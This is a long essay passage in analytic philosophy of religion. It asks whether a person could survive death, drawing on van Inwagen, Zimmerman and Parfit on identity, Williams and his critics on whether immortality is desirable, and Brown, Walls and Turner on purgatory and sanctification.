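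The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, a Christian and a materialist about people, argues that reassembling a person's atoms would not bring her back, even if they had never been part of anyone else. Few of the atoms that make up Anna at forty will still be part of her at eighty, so God could collect both sets and build two women. They can't both be Anna, and neither has a better claim to be her.

Van Inwagen also imagines monks who claim to own a manuscript in St Augustine's own hand. They admit that it burned long ago but say God put its atoms back in place. Van Inwagen denies that this is the original manuscript. Similarly, he thinks a living body lasts only as long as its life, the process by which it keeps itself going. The arrangement of its parts at one moment must help to cause their arrangement at the next. If God uses the dead Anna as a blueprint for a new body, her old body affects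 the new one only through God's mind, so van Inwagen would consider the new woman a replica.

In 1978 van Inwagen suggested that God might avoid this by taking away the real body, or only the brain and nervous system, at the moment of death and leaving an imitation for the family to bury. Taliaferro and Knuths (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Philosophy of Religion*, object that God would be deceiving people, and that the relics of saints would be pieces of sculpture. Van Inwagen replied that the false corpse shows what death would have meant if Christ had not overcome it. But as Taliaferro and Knuths point out, nobody can see the exchange, so it is unclear how anyone could learn this from it. Van Inwagen later said that God might well have other ways.

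Zimmerman (1999), in *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival*, describes one that leaves the real corpse behind. He had once helped a friend dissect a body, and he compares finding a dead brain in a skull to finding a dinosaur skeleton in the ground. God could have planted either of them, but this is not a satisfying picture of how God works. Zimmerman's alternative takes its name from cartoons in which a character survives in a falling elevator by jumping out just before it hits the ground. Applied to Anna, it works like this:

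1. Just before Anna's body stops being alive, God gives every particle in it the power to produce a second particle in the next world.
2. The original particles stay where they are and become her corpse.
3. The new particles appear in the next world, either immediately or far in the future. They form a living body like Anna's because her particles formed one.
4. The corpse is not alive, so only one living body continues her life, and Anna is that body.

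David Lewis objected that Anna would arrive in heaven at the point of death. Zimmerman answers that God could heal her the moment she arrived, just as he could have healed her on earth. *The "Falling Elevator" and Resurrection from the Dead* objects instead that Christians believe in resurrection after a true death, while Zimmerman describes someone escaping death. This objection matters for Christian doctrine, but Anna only wants to know whether she would be the person in heaven.

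More worryingly, her survival depends on what happens to the body she leaves behind. Under Zimmerman's rule, if a life continues in two living bodies, the person is the one that comes first in time, and if neither comes first, she ceases to exist. Suppose Ayer's particles had produced a second living body in the next world during the four minutes when his heart stopped. If it had appeared after a delay, the man in the hospital would have been Ayer and the man in the next world a replica. If it had appeared at once, neither man would have been Ayer.

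Baber (2024), in *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival*, thinks this kind of rule is reasonable for ships. If workers replace a ship's planks one by one while a collector builds a second ship from the old planks, the repaired ship is the original. If nobody had repaired it, the collector's ship would have been. But Baber thinks people feel strongly that something with no effect on them can't determine whether they survive. Zimmerman also finds the rule implausible, but he argues that van Inwagen can't avoid it. A person can survive the loss of half her brain. But if both halves lived on in separate bodies, the two resulting people could not both be her, so whether one half continues her life depends on what happens to the other.

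Some philosophers doubt that a particle could have the power to produce another at a distance. Zimmerman suggests that God could instead command that there be a body just like Anna's at her death. He compares this to Frederick the Great ordering his messengers to bring him the tallest man in the kingdom. Which man they bring depends on how tall the men are, as well as on the king's order. Similarly, the details of the new body would depend on Anna's body, not on a blueprint in God's mind.

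This may satisfy van Inwagen's condition, but it makes Anna's survival depend on how God words the command. The woman who wakes is a replica if God lists the position of every atom, but she is Anna if he says "like Anna". The two women would be exactly alike, down to their memories of childhood. It is hard to see why Anna should look forward to one woman's life and regard the other as a stranger. Hasker (2011), in *Materialism and the Resurrection*, reviewed the defences of the falling elevator and concluded that its prospects were "not bright".

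### The same mind, continued by someone

Many philosophers prefer to repair Locke's account. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit replaced memory with a wider set of links. An essay in Boston Review gives the example of someone on a beach who decides at noon to go home at sunset, picks up her towel at dusk because of that decision, and remembers the hot sand in the evening. Parfit calls such direct links psychological connectedness. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping stretches of connectedness, like strips of paper glued together into a much longer one.

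This solves the problem of the general. He has no memory of the beating, but he is linked to the officer and the officer is linked to the boy. It also makes an afterlife easy to arrange. God wouldn't need Anna's soul or her atoms, because he could give a new body a mind that continued hers. (Whether it would have to keep her values is a separate question.)

However, God could make two people, whom the Notre Dame lecture calls Fric and Frac. Each would continue Anna's mind equally well, so if one of them is Anna, the other is too. But then Fric and Frac would be the same person. Since they are two people, neither is Anna.

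Parfit's solution was to add the condition that a person survives only if her psychological life doesn't branch. If God makes only Fric, Fric is Anna. But if he makes Frac a week later, Anna's mind has branched, so Fric is not Anna, although nothing has happened to Fric. The Notre Dame lecture objects that making Frac surely doesn't kill anyone. Zimmerman's rule would help here, since Fric came first, but not if God made both at the same moment.

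Believers in souls can say that Anna is whichever of the two has her soul, even if nobody can find out which one does. Lewis proposed that there were two people all along, who shared the earlier part of their lives as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac. If so, the number of people sitting at Anna's workbench today would depend on what God does after she dies.

Baber prefers the view that a person is a momentary stage, which persists because later stages are connected to it in the right way. A stage can have two successors, so Anna could persist as both Fric and Frac. The drawback is that she is never strictly identical to anyone who exists later, including the woman who will open the workshop tomorrow. Anna may find that hard to accept, but if it is true, she has always looked forward to tomorrow without strict identity, and she could look forward to an afterlife in the same way.

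### Parfit on what matters in survival

Parfit reached a similar conclusion while keeping the ordinary idea that people last through time. He used an imaginary operation on someone whose two brain hemispheres can each do the work of the whole brain. If Anna is the patient, his argument runs:

1. If surgeons transplanted one hemisphere into a new body and destroyed the other, Anna would survive and would have everything that matters in survival.
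2. If they transplanted each hemisphere into a different body, two people would wake up, Lefty and Righty. Anna's relation to each would be just like her relation to the single survivor.
3. Anna would not be Lefty or Righty. She can't be both, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim than the other.
4. Whether her relation to a future person contains what matters depends on that relation, and not on whether there is also somebody else.

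Therefore Anna would have what matters in survival although neither person was her, so identity is not what matters.

A thought experiment supports the fourth premise. Suppose Anna could bribe the nurse to drop one hemisphere on the floor. Only one person would wake up, and that person would be Anna. Without the bribe, her mind would continue in two people, and she would be neither of them. It seems absurd for her to pay to have half her brain destroyed in order to survive, when she would otherwise have as much psychological continuation in each of two people. *Boston Review* compares survival to owning a corkscrew, which a person can lose without regret if she gains a butler who opens the wine.

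Lewis and believers in souls reject the third premise. If someone thinks that Anna's soul goes with one hemisphere, they would consider it reckless to bribe the nurse, who might drop that hemisphere. So people can have a good reason not to bribe the nurse even if they think that only identity matters. This weakens Parfit's argument for anyone who already believes in souls, but not for a materialist.

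A materialist can do better by accepting what Parfit says about the operation and limiting what follows from it. Lefty and Righty each have half of Anna's living brain, so the argument shows, at most, that it doesn't matter whether more than one person continues from her. It leaves open whether some of her brain must continue too. Parfit thought that what fundamentally matters is that her psychology continues, in her or in someone else. But someone could accept all four premises and still regard a replica in heaven as a stranger, because it has no part of the original brain. To persuade that person, Parfit needs a further reason to think that it doesn't matter how a mind continues. The two versions of God's command provide one, since it is hard to care which of them produced the woman who wakes, but they don't prove the point. Someone convinced that bodies matter could say that both women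 are strangers.

If Parfit is right, Anna can have reason to care about the survivor almost as she cares about herself, whether or not the survivor is her. But psychological connections can weaken with time, and if her concern should weaken with them, the distant future gives her less reason to prepare. Suppose that the connections fade steadily after her death and have disappeared after 600 years. A year in the afterlife then counts for half as much on average, and plan B is worth 820 units. If they disappear after 100 years, plan B is worth only 370, and she should stay with plan A. (Both sums ignore any fading before she dies.)

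On Parfit's view, the news also matters less to her because death was never quite as bad as she thought. Her children share some of her opinions and may carry out some of her plans after she dies, so a little of her psychology would continue even without an afterlife. Parfit wrote that when he saw this, "my death seems to me less bad". For most people, a daughter's habit of sewing spines the way her mother did will be a small consolation compared with 600 more years of life, but on this view the difference between having an afterlife and having none is one of degree.

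Anna doesn't have to decide which account is correct before she acts. Suppose that rebirth without memory still makes up 80 of her 90 percentage points, and that in the other 10 the survivor would be Anna on any account. If she gives a one-in-four chance to the view that she goes wherever her soul goes, her probability of surviving is 10% plus a quarter of 80%, which is 30%. Plan B is then worth 640 units, and she should choose it. If she were instead certain of one account, the news would affect her self-interest as follows:

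| What makes the survivor matter to Anna as herself | Does the news give her a self-interested reason to change her plans? | How strong is the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| The same soul | Yes, even if she is reborn without memories | Full strength for as long as her soul lasts |
| The same consciousness, as Locke understood it | Yes, if the survivor remembers her life | Full strength until the memories go, when the account contradicts itself |
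| The same living body | Only if her body escapes destruction, as in van Inwagen's or Zimmerman's story | Weak, unless her evidence points to an afterlife of that kind |
| The same mind, without branching | Yes, if exactly one survivor continues her mind | Full strength with one survivor, none with two |
| Psychological connections, with or without identity | Yes, even if there are two survivors | Strong at first, then weaker as the connections fade |

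## Whether a person's values must survive for survival to be worth wanting

Parfit held that what matters in survival is that a person's psychology continues. But the survivor might keep some parts of Anna's psychology and lose others. She might remember every book Anna ever bound but no longer see any point in binding books. Bernard Williams thought that such a loss could leave Anna with no reason to want the survivor's life. His lecture "The Makropulos Case" (1973) is about living for ever on earth, but its argument applies to any long life after death.

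Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos is a singer whose father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tried out an elixir of life on her. She has stayed the same age for 300 years and has done everything she wanted to do, many times over. "In the end it is the same," she says, "singing and silence." She refuses another dose and dies.

### Williams's dilemma

Williams explains her decision by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one a person has on the assumption that she will be alive. Someone who is thinking of killing herself may still want a warm room and a meal that evening, but these desires don't give her a reason to stay alive. A categorical desire, such as wanting to see her children grow up or to finish a novel, does give her a reason to go on living. Anna's desire for comfort is mostly conditional, while her desires to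 be with her children and to bind books are categorical.

He also sets two conditions that a future life must meet if a person is to have a reason now to want it. The identity condition is that the one who lives it must be her. The attractiveness condition is that it must offer some hope for the aims she has now. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct the argument in stages, which come to this:

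1. Given enough time, a person will either satisfy each of her categorical desires or lose interest in it.
2. After that, she will either have no categorical desires or have acquired completely new ones.
3. If she has none, she will be as bored as Elina and will have nothing to live for.
4. If she has new ones, that life will not answer to anything she cares about now, and the person living it may not be her.

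Therefore there is some future date beyond which she has no reason now to want to live.

The conclusion is about the reasons she has today, so it allows that someone with new desires might be delighted to be alive. The argument requires only a life that outlasts the person's present desires, not an endless one, so Anna's 600 years could be enough. Boredom would be worse for Anna than for Elina, because Elina could stop taking the elixir, while nothing in Anna's evidence suggests that the dead can leave.

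### Can a person run out of things to live for?

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, reject the first premise. Some pleasures are self-exhausting. A climber may want to reach the top of Everest once and never again. Other pleasures are repeatable. People go back to music, good food, sex and prayer all their lives without tiring of them, as long as they leave enough time in between. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it.

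Water is a poor example, because the desire for it is conditional on being alive. Lamont could have enjoyed every glass without having any reason to stay alive for the next one. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin's better examples are projects that aren't about the agent's own experiences. Someone who wants to cure diseases will see new ones appear as fast as she cures the old, and someone who wants to read every good novel will finish her list and find that other people have written more. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams and his followers think of life as a library with a fixed number of books, which an immortal reader would eventually finish.

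Shelly Kagan, who sides with Williams, grants that there would always be new paintings, but he worries that after a billion of them, another would not be new in a way that could still engage anyone. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that this treats a painting as information, and that it would be bizarre to say the same about friends.

In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman agrees with Kagan that people get bored when they lose interest, and that they can lose interest in something that still gives them pleasure. A musician who masters every instrument and then keeps inventing more will always have another to learn, but a trumpet with a slightly longer bell is unlikely to hold her attention. An aim that could last for ever has to keep giving a person something different to think about. Gorman suggests two aims that might do this. One is to paint the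 best picture one has ever painted, an aim a painter can achieve and then immediately have again. The other is to do one good deed a day, since other people's needs keep changing.

Anna could want to bind the best book she has ever bound, and it's plausible that this desire would keep her interested for 600 years. She can't be sure that it would do so forever. According to Gorman, people could find out whether they would stay interested forever only by living far longer than anybody has, so nobody has good grounds for assuming that they would.

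Forgetting might make an endless life less boring. Christopher Belshaw points out that a person who is bored by *Hamlet* the twentieth time is bored partly because she remembers the other nineteen. The fading of memory, which was a problem for Locke's account of identity, would then be good for the survivor, who could discover bookbinding all over again. Roy Perrett finds the prospect of endlessly forgetting and repeating one's progress nauseating, and Gorman adds that an intelligent immortal would guess that this was happening to her. Whether she minded would depend on her temperament. Gardeners know that they have planted the same beds before and will plant them again, and many don't find this futile.

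Boredom also might not remove every reason to live. Thaddeus Metz imagines that Mother Teresa was bored by every minute of her work with the sick. Her life would still have had a point, because the people she nursed needed her. The same would be true of Anna if someone in the next world needed her. So the first half of Williams's dilemma describes what could happen to some people, perhaps most, in an endless life, but he has not shown that it must happen to everyone.

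### Would new aims make her someone else?

The other half of the dilemma depends on what happens to a person when her categorical desires change. Matheson, in *Practical Identity*, shows that these desires can't be what makes someone numerically the same person. If she had to keep all of them, she would cease to exist whenever she lost one. If she only had to keep some, the account would face Reid's objection to Locke, because sharing some desires, like remembering, is not transitive.

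Matheson therefore takes Williams to be talking about practical identity. He imagines a man called Stan, who loves pasta and has built all his plans around going to Italy to learn how to make it. Stan recovers from a car accident and goes back to his job, but he no longer likes pasta or wants to go to Italy, so his plans have gone too. Nobody has died, but his friends might say that he isn't the person he used to be, and they would treat him differently in some ways.

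Matheson argues that people care more about practical identity than about merely continuing to exist. In Matheson's example, an elixir of life slowly changes your character, over several years, into the kind you most despise. Because the change is gradual, every serious theory of numerical identity implies that you would survive it. Matheson would still refuse the elixir and expects that most people would too.

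Now suppose someone forces you to drink it. Matheson distinguishes two kinds of concern you could have about the person you would become. You could anticipate her experiences, and if you learned that someone was going to torture her, you would be afraid. But if she was going to enjoy torturing puppies, you would not want her to succeed at it. Matheson concludes that anticipating experiences goes with numerical identity, and wanting someone to flourish as you want yourself to flourish goes with practical identity. The two kinds of concern nearly always occur together, so people seldom notice that they have both.

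He supports this with a thought experiment in which God creates a duplicate of you as you were before you drank the elixir, and you must decide whether the duplicate or the person you have become will look after your family. You would choose the duplicate. But this doesn't show much about self-concern, because you would choose whoever was kinder to your family. A man who knows he will be drunk every evening might prefer to leave his children with a sober neighbour without treating the neighbour as himself. The example of the puppies is better evidence, since it concerns what you want for the person herself.

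### Matheson's dilemma for the afterlife

Matheson applies the distinction to life after death. In some accounts of the afterlife, little or nothing of a person's character survives. If her soul goes on to another body with another mind, she may have reason to dread that person's pain, but her practical identity is gone from the start. In other accounts, she arrives with her character intact but goes on changing. In about sixty years, the boy who robbed an orchard became a general with entirely different aims. An afterlife lasts far longer, so eventually she will have nothing left of the character she has now.

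A believer could answer that God will keep her character as it is. Matheson replies that she would then probably become bored, for the reason Williams gave. He doubts that even repeatable pleasures would prevent this, since people have found them repeatable only within very short lives. Nor does it help to say that heaven is too good for anyone to be bored there, because a guest can have a dull evening even in a home that its owner calls the "fun house" and fills with amusing things.

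In an eternal afterlife, either a person's character changes until the survivor is no longer her in the sense she cares about, or it stays fixed and she gets bored. Matheson concludes that it is absurd to look forward to an eternal afterlife. He adds that this is a problem only for the person looking forward. The later people may have interesting and meaningful lives, and it will not matter to them that an earlier person had no stake in those lives. He writes that, for all we know, "we might now be living someone else's afterlife", and that our lives would be no worse for it.

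The argument's weak point is the word "eventually". Even if Anna will have lost her present character after 200 years, she still has those 200 years to look forward to, and in the first of them she will be almost exactly who she is now. If a man is told that he will live to 120 but be senile for the last ten years, it would not be absurd for him to welcome the news. Matheson shows that Anna shouldn't look forward to *all* of an endless afterlife as her own. That would disappoint some believers, but Anna could still be very pleased.

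The elixir also combines two changes, since the drinker becomes different and becomes someone she despises. Jeff McMahan describes a case in which a person becomes different without becoming worse. You are twenty and will die within five years unless you take a cure, which will give you about sixty happy years and a new personality. You will love the music you now hate, lose touch with your closest friends and take up projects that now seem bizarre. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. Hesitating seems right, but refusing is much less clearly wise, and many people who were actually dying would surely take the cure.

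A gradual change seems easier to accept. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads of a rope, which overlap although none runs the whole length. On this view, Anna has reason to care about a woman with none of her present projects, provided each project led into the next. But Marya Schechtman had already pointed out that someone can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly. The elixir supports her point, since it works slowly but is still horrible because of its end result.

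David Benatar has the strongest objection to requiring that a future life fit a person's present aims, which is that the requirement would apply to children. At seven, Anna had never bound a book and might have thought it a dismal way to spend a life. If a future life must fit the desires a person has now, she had no reason at that age to want to grow into the woman she became, which is absurd. A defender of Williams could say that a child has few settled aims and expects to acquire others, so she has less to lose than a woman of forty. That is true, but it makes the condition a matter of degree, because Anna's aims are not completely settled at forty either.

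The philosopher Meghan Sullivan goes further and denies that the difference matters. In Commonweal in 2019, she admitted that she feels disingenuous when she says in the creed at Mass that she looks forward to the life of the world to come. She wants to take a bicycle trip and write more books, and the Bible seems to promise hymns and construction work. But she argues that when we assess a very different future, the only relevant question is whether the life would be worthwhile for us while we were living it, not how different it would be or whether we can imagine it from the inside. Her main evidence is that people without disabilities predict that their lives would become much worse if they were disabled, but many disabled people report a quality of life comparable with everybody else's.

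This evidence should make Anna distrust her gloomier forecasts. It bears less directly on a change of values, because a person who loses the use of her legs may go on caring about the same people and ideals. Sullivan's test also can't explain why anybody would refuse the elixir. Suppose that a drink gives Anna 600 more years, and that whoever is living them will count each year as worth 2 units. For the first 200 she is still recognisably herself. Afterwards she has another character:

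| What she becomes after 200 years | Total by the later woman's standards | Total by Anna's present values |
|---|---|---|
| Someone whose interests Anna finds merely dull (0 a year) | 1,200 | 400 |
| Someone who enjoys cruelty (−1 a year) | 1,200 | 0 |

Sullivan's test gives the same answer in both rows. Anna's present values don't, and if she thought the cruel years any worse than −1 each, she should pour the drink away. So a future life doesn't have to serve her present aims to be worth wanting, but it has to be one that she doesn't find repugnant. (Anna might reasonably give the dull years something above 0, since she can look forward to enjoying them even if she can't yet see the attraction.)

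### Losing the things one values

Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* (2021), keeps Williams's two conditions but thinks Williams was wrong to base them on desires. Elina's boredom illustrates the problem. If she has lost all her categorical desires, then by Williams's own identity condition she is no longer Elina, so the bored person can't be Elina. If she still has them but is indifferent to them, then she can have a categorical desire without identifying with it. A further desire can't explain what identifying with a desire is, because she might not identify with that one either, so the explanation must be something other than desire. Watson's example of a squash player who wants to smash his opponent's face but sees no value in doing so suggests that people identify with a desire when they value its object.

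Mitchell-Yellin describes valuing much as Scheffler does, and includes in it a wish to protect the valued thing. A long life might therefore satisfy our desires without exhausting what we value. It makes no sense to keep wanting a watch once you have it, but that is usually when you start to value it. Protecting something is also never quite finished. A woman who married at eighteen and holds her husband's hand as he dies in his eighties still loves him after so many years together. Even a father too tired to care about a scratch on his watch may search frantically through the recycling bin when he thinks he has thrown it away.

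Mitchell-Yellin thinks the main danger in a very long life is that the things a person values will disappear. Once the recycling plant has melted the watch down, the father can still treasure his memory of it, but he can't keep track of its condition or protect it. Someone who lived for ever on earth would lose mortal friends, landscapes and whole professions in this way.

An afterlife changes the calculation in both directions. Mitchell-Yellin allows that death might not end a relationship if people survive as souls that can interact, so Anna's news makes her love for her children safer than she had thought. But dying would also take her, all at once, out of the world where nearly everything else she values is. How her four main values would do depends on the kind of afterlife:

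| What Anna values | What has to exist | Would it exist after death? |
|---|---|---|
| Her children | The children, and some way to know how they are | Yes, if they survive too, though she might have decades without news |
| Her craft | Hands, materials and a use for books | Only in an afterlife with bodies and things to make |
| Honesty | Other people whom she could deceive | Yes, unless everyone can read everyone else's mind |
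| Comfort | Feelings, and perhaps a body | Probably, but it was never much of a reason to go on |

If nobody could hide a thought in the world of telepathic souls that H. H. Price described, Anna would never have to resist lying there. Mitchell-Yellin imagines an oracle telling him that his watch will be safe for ever, and he grants that he would then no longer need to stay alive to look after it. Anna's honesty would be similarly secure, and she would not need to do anything to maintain it.

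Mitchell-Yellin says that when the valued thing no longer exists, the reasonable response is to stop valuing it. This seems too quick in Anna's case. He explains the tired father by saying that a person can be disposed to care about something without showing it, because other things get in the way. Two centuries without leather could likewise keep Anna from showing that she cares about her craft. If someone then handed her a knife and a calfskin and she went straight to the bench, it would be more natural to say that she had valued her craft all along than that she had stopped and started again. Losing the objects of her values would not by itself make her a different person, but it would leave her with much less to live for. Her survival would then meet Williams's identity condition but not his condition of attractiveness.

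### When people say that someone is no longer the same

Mitchell-Yellin also appeals to experiments on what makes people say that someone has become a different person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) report five of them in *The Essential Moral Self*. In one, participants imagined meeting someone they had known at 25 and had not seen for forty years. They were most likely to call the acquaintance a different person if the change was moral, such as no longer being able to tell right from wrong or no longer caring about other people's suffering. Across the five experiments, participants treated moral traits as the most essential part of a person's identity, self and soul. Memories came next, especially emotional and autobiographical ones, and perception and basic cognitive abilities came last.

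People may be bad at judging imaginary cases, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, studied real ones. They recruited 248 people who had a relative with one of three diseases, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly damages movement, served as a comparison. The researchers used statistical models to find which losses went with the feeling that the patient was no longer the same person. Moral damage had the largest effect, while memory loss had no measurable effect. Frontotemporal dementia changed perceived identity more than the other two diseases did.

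A later paper, *Investigating the Moral Self*, reports that people see moral change as altering a person's identity more than memory loss does, even when the change is for the better. According to Heiphetz (2018), adults think that they and other people would change more by giving up a widely shared moral belief, such as one about murder, than a controversial one, such as one about abortion.

These findings only partly support Williams. His categorical desires are mostly projects, like finishing a book, and participants gave preferences much less weight than morals. If the participants are right, a survivor who has lost all interest in bookbinding would still be Anna as long as she is honest and kind. She would not be Anna if she lied to her customers, even if she still loved bookbinding. Anna may disagree, since she values herself as a craftswoman as well as a person who does not lie. The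 findings fit Mitchell-Yellin's proposal better, though he admits that the "moral traits" in these studies are only some of what people value.

They also can't show whether the survivor would be numerically Anna. Nichols told Mitchell-Yellin that he and his colleagues now take the judgments to be about qualitative identity (how alike two people are in character) and not necessarily numerical identity. The results for memory are less relevant to rebirth than they look, because a patient with Alzheimer's disease has the same face and voice, and usually some of the same memories and habits. His relatives' answers don't show what they would say about a baby in another country with none of these.

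The relatives were also judging from outside. Whether a man is still kind matters a great deal to the people who live with him, but he may dread losing his memories more than they do. In *Investigating the Moral Self*, people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy gave less extra weight to morality, or none, when judging identity. People seem to judge whether someone is still the same person by the qualities they themselves care about in people. If so, the experiments are good evidence about what people value in one another, and Anna has to work out for herself what she would need to find in the survivor.

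### Should Anna prefer values that can last?

If Anna wants the survivor to be her in the practical sense, she might think she should start caring now about things she wouldn't lose at death. Mathematics doesn't require leather or any other material, so if she came to love it as she now loves bookbinding, she could continue it in almost any afterlife, and more of her would survive.

This plan is partly self-defeating. If Anna gives up her love of bookbinding at forty for fear of losing it at eighty, she loses it forty years earlier. The survivor would more closely resemble the woman who died, but only because Anna had already changed before her death.

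She could instead keep bookbinding and add mathematics. Gorman's account of Williams suggests why this might not work either. Anna is free to take up mathematics, tennis or Japanese, but she may not be able to care about them, because what a person can come to care about depends on who she is and what she has already done. An interest she adopts just to have interests is like an airline passenger's interest in finding her seat, which she wants to find only because she wants to get to London. Williams thought that even the bare wish to stay alive could not keep a person going unless she wanted to live for something. She would be alienated from a project she picked from a list of durable ones.

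But people do come to love things they took up for other reasons. In one of Mitchell-Yellin's examples, a man moving house packs a family heirloom carefully only because his grandmother gave it to him. While looking for a shelf for it, he realises that he now thinks it worth displaying and is relieved that it survived the journey. Anna might likewise sign up for an evening class in geometry with eternity in mind, and find after a year that she is staying up late over a proof. Her interest would then be genuine and would no longer depend on how long geometry lasts, and she would carry on even if her evidence for an afterlife turned out to be forged.

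So wanting to last can give Anna a reason to try something, but not a reason to think it good. Suppose bookbinding is worth 4 units a year to her and can last only the 40 years until she dies, for a total of 160. Geometry is worth only 1 unit a year to her, but she could do it for those 40 years and, if she survives death, for another 600. If the probability that she survives is 90%, geometry has an expected worth of 40 + 0.9 × 600, or 580, which gives her a strong reason to make room for it. But if she sees no value in geometry at all, 600 years of it are worth nothing to her, and being able to continue it after death gives her no reason to take it up.

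Preferring a value because it lasts gets the order of reasons backwards. Anna wants to go on living because of her children and her work. If she chose what to care about by how long it would keep her wanting to live, she could not say why she should want to. How long something lasts is also a poor guide to its worth. A parent doesn't love a child's seventh year less because it lasts only a year, and people don't choose friends by how long they are likely to live.

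A more modest version of the plan is for Anna to ask whether she loves books in particular, which require leather, or loves making useful things carefully, which doesn't. She may never have asked this before. If she finds that she would be just as happy building boats, or whatever people build in the afterlife, then more of what she cares about can survive than she thought, without any change in her values. She should be a little suspicious of this finding, because she wants it to be true. She could test it by spending a few days in a friend's boatyard and noticing whether she misses the books.

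## How suddenly and how far a character may change in heaven

Anna can decide whether to take up geometry or spend a few days in a boatyard, but she might have less say in how her values change in the afterlife that many Christians expect. Christians traditionally hold that people who go to heaven still have faults when they die, and that nobody in heaven can do wrong. Something therefore has to change them after death without turning them into other people, since otherwise the people in heaven would not be the ones who had lived on earth.

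Suppose that part of Anna's 90% belongs to a heaven of this kind. She is honest and loves her children, but she has never mended her old quarrel, and she would have to lose the grudge, which she rather enjoys.

### The dilemma of sanctification

In theology, sanctification means making a flawed character morally perfect. Vander Laan's *The Sanctification Argument for Purgatory* explains a dilemma about it from the philosopher Justin Barnard. Barnard divides people with saving faith into the sanctified, whose character is so settled that they can no longer sin, and the lapsable, who still could. If heaven is perfect by nature, it seems to have no room for the lapsable. So either saving faith does not guarantee a place in heaven, or heaven is not perfect.

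In an interview for Modern Reformation's *Can We Ever Be Holy Enough?* (2003), the philosopher Jerry Walls listed four things that could happen to believers who die with faults. They could go to hell, they could go to heaven with their faults intact, God could perfect them instantly by himself, or God could go on improving them after death. Walls favours the last, which would take place in a purgatory that makes people better rather than one that punishes them for their sins. According to Christianity Today's *Purgatory Is Hope* (2013), he thinks even Protestants, who have usually rejected purgatory, should be able to accept this version.

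Vander Laan finds a gap in the dilemma. Nobody can sin in heaven, and the lapsable can sin, but it doesn't follow that the lapsable can't be in heaven. Similarly, nobody can stand while sitting, and five-year-olds can stand, but five-year-olds sometimes sit. God could let Anna in with her grudge and, until it faded, keep her out of any situation in which she would act on it. Pawl and Timpe (2009), in *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven*, object to relying on such protection. If a man is prone to adultery and his wife keeps him away from every temptation, he behaves well but is no better a man. Vander Laan can agree, because he thinks the protection would last only until the person's character had improved. But then Anna's character still has to change, in heaven instead of purgatory.

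### Why the change might have to be slow

The philosopher David Brown argued in 1985 that only purgatory would do. Davis (2025), in *Time to Be Saved?*, sets out two of Brown's arguments. One is about time:

1. People are morally imperfect when they die.
2. In heaven, everyone is morally perfect.
3. So either people change abruptly, or there is a state in between in which they change gradually.
4. It is inconceivable that beings who live in time should change so abruptly.

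Therefore, if there is a heaven, there is a purgatory.

Brown supports the fourth premise by comparing sin to smoking. A smoker can give up in a day, but the craving lasts much longer. This is true of smokers, but it doesn't show that God couldn't remove a craving overnight. Brown's other argument gives a reason why he shouldn't:

1. People can know and identify themselves only through continuity with their past.
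2. The more a later person's character differs from an earlier one's, the more likely she is to doubt that she is the same person.
3. A perfect character differs dramatically from anyone's character on earth.
4. So without a stage in between, someone in heaven would have no reasonable ground for believing that she was the person who died.

Therefore, belief in heaven makes sense only if there is also a purgatory.

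Walls points out that this argument concerns what people have reason to believe about themselves. Anna could wake up perfect and wrongly doubt that she was Anna. Davis replies that her practical identity would still be in danger. He compares her to characters in *Star Trek* who avoid the transporter, a machine that takes people apart and reassembles them elsewhere, because they fear it would produce only a perfect copy of them.

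God could presumably settle Anna's doubt by telling her what had happened, but Brown thinks this would not be enough. If someone told her that a thing she had never thought wrong was a heinous crime, she could hardly regard the new opinion as her own. She would have to discover it for herself, and that takes time. This is a good point, but it implies that time matters only because discovery usually requires it.

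Some defenders of purgatory make the stronger claim that a sudden leap to perfection would destroy the person. Barnard compares the leap to an operation that would cure a patient's disease but that she is too frail to survive. *Purgatory Puzzles* (Turner, 2017) collects other examples before attacking the claim. Adam Green imagines Bob, a cowardly and arrogant film character who goes off screen and returns shortly afterwards with no faults. Viewers might suspect that an impostor had replaced him. Walls says that readers of *A Christmas Carol* would be bewildered if Scrooge went from miserly to generous in an instant.

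The viewers are suspicious of Bob because they didn't see what happened to him, so their suspicion reflects their limited evidence. In Dickens's story, the ghosts change Scrooge in a single night, and readers accept the change because they have watched him look at his lonely childhood and his neglected grave. If a night is long enough for Scrooge, the case for purgatory depends less on how long a change takes than on what happens during it.

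### Turner's reply

Turner thinks Christians already have to believe that people can become perfect in an instant. His argument is about the parousia, the return of Christ at the end of the present world:

1. When Christ returns, he will complete a new creation in which everyone is morally perfect.
2. One second earlier, there will be morally imperfect people alive on earth who are about to enter it.
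3. So some imperfect people will become perfect instantly.
4. Whatever will happen is possible.

Therefore, it is possible for an imperfect person to become perfect instantly.

Turner bases the second premise on a letter in which the apostle Paul tells the Christians of Corinth that they will all change "in the twinkling of an eye". A defender of purgatory could say that humanity will have died out by then, or that everyone alive will already be perfect, or that the imperfect will be lost. Turner answers that Paul, who admitted to struggling with sin, expected to be among those changed if Christ came soon, and that the Corinthians were not moral exemplars either.

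Anna has no particular reason to trust Paul's letter. But Turner has two further arguments, which apply to any afterlife with a deadline. Suppose that Jones dies two seconds before Christ returns. One second in purgatory seems too short for a gradual change, and so do two seconds and three. Since nobody can say how much time would be enough, Turner sees no clear reason to think that any is necessary. This is the weaker argument, because nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap either, yet one grain is not a heap. His other argument is that if some minimum time is necessary, even God cannot save people who die too late to get it. That is a problem for Walls, who believes that God gives everyone every opportunity to be saved.

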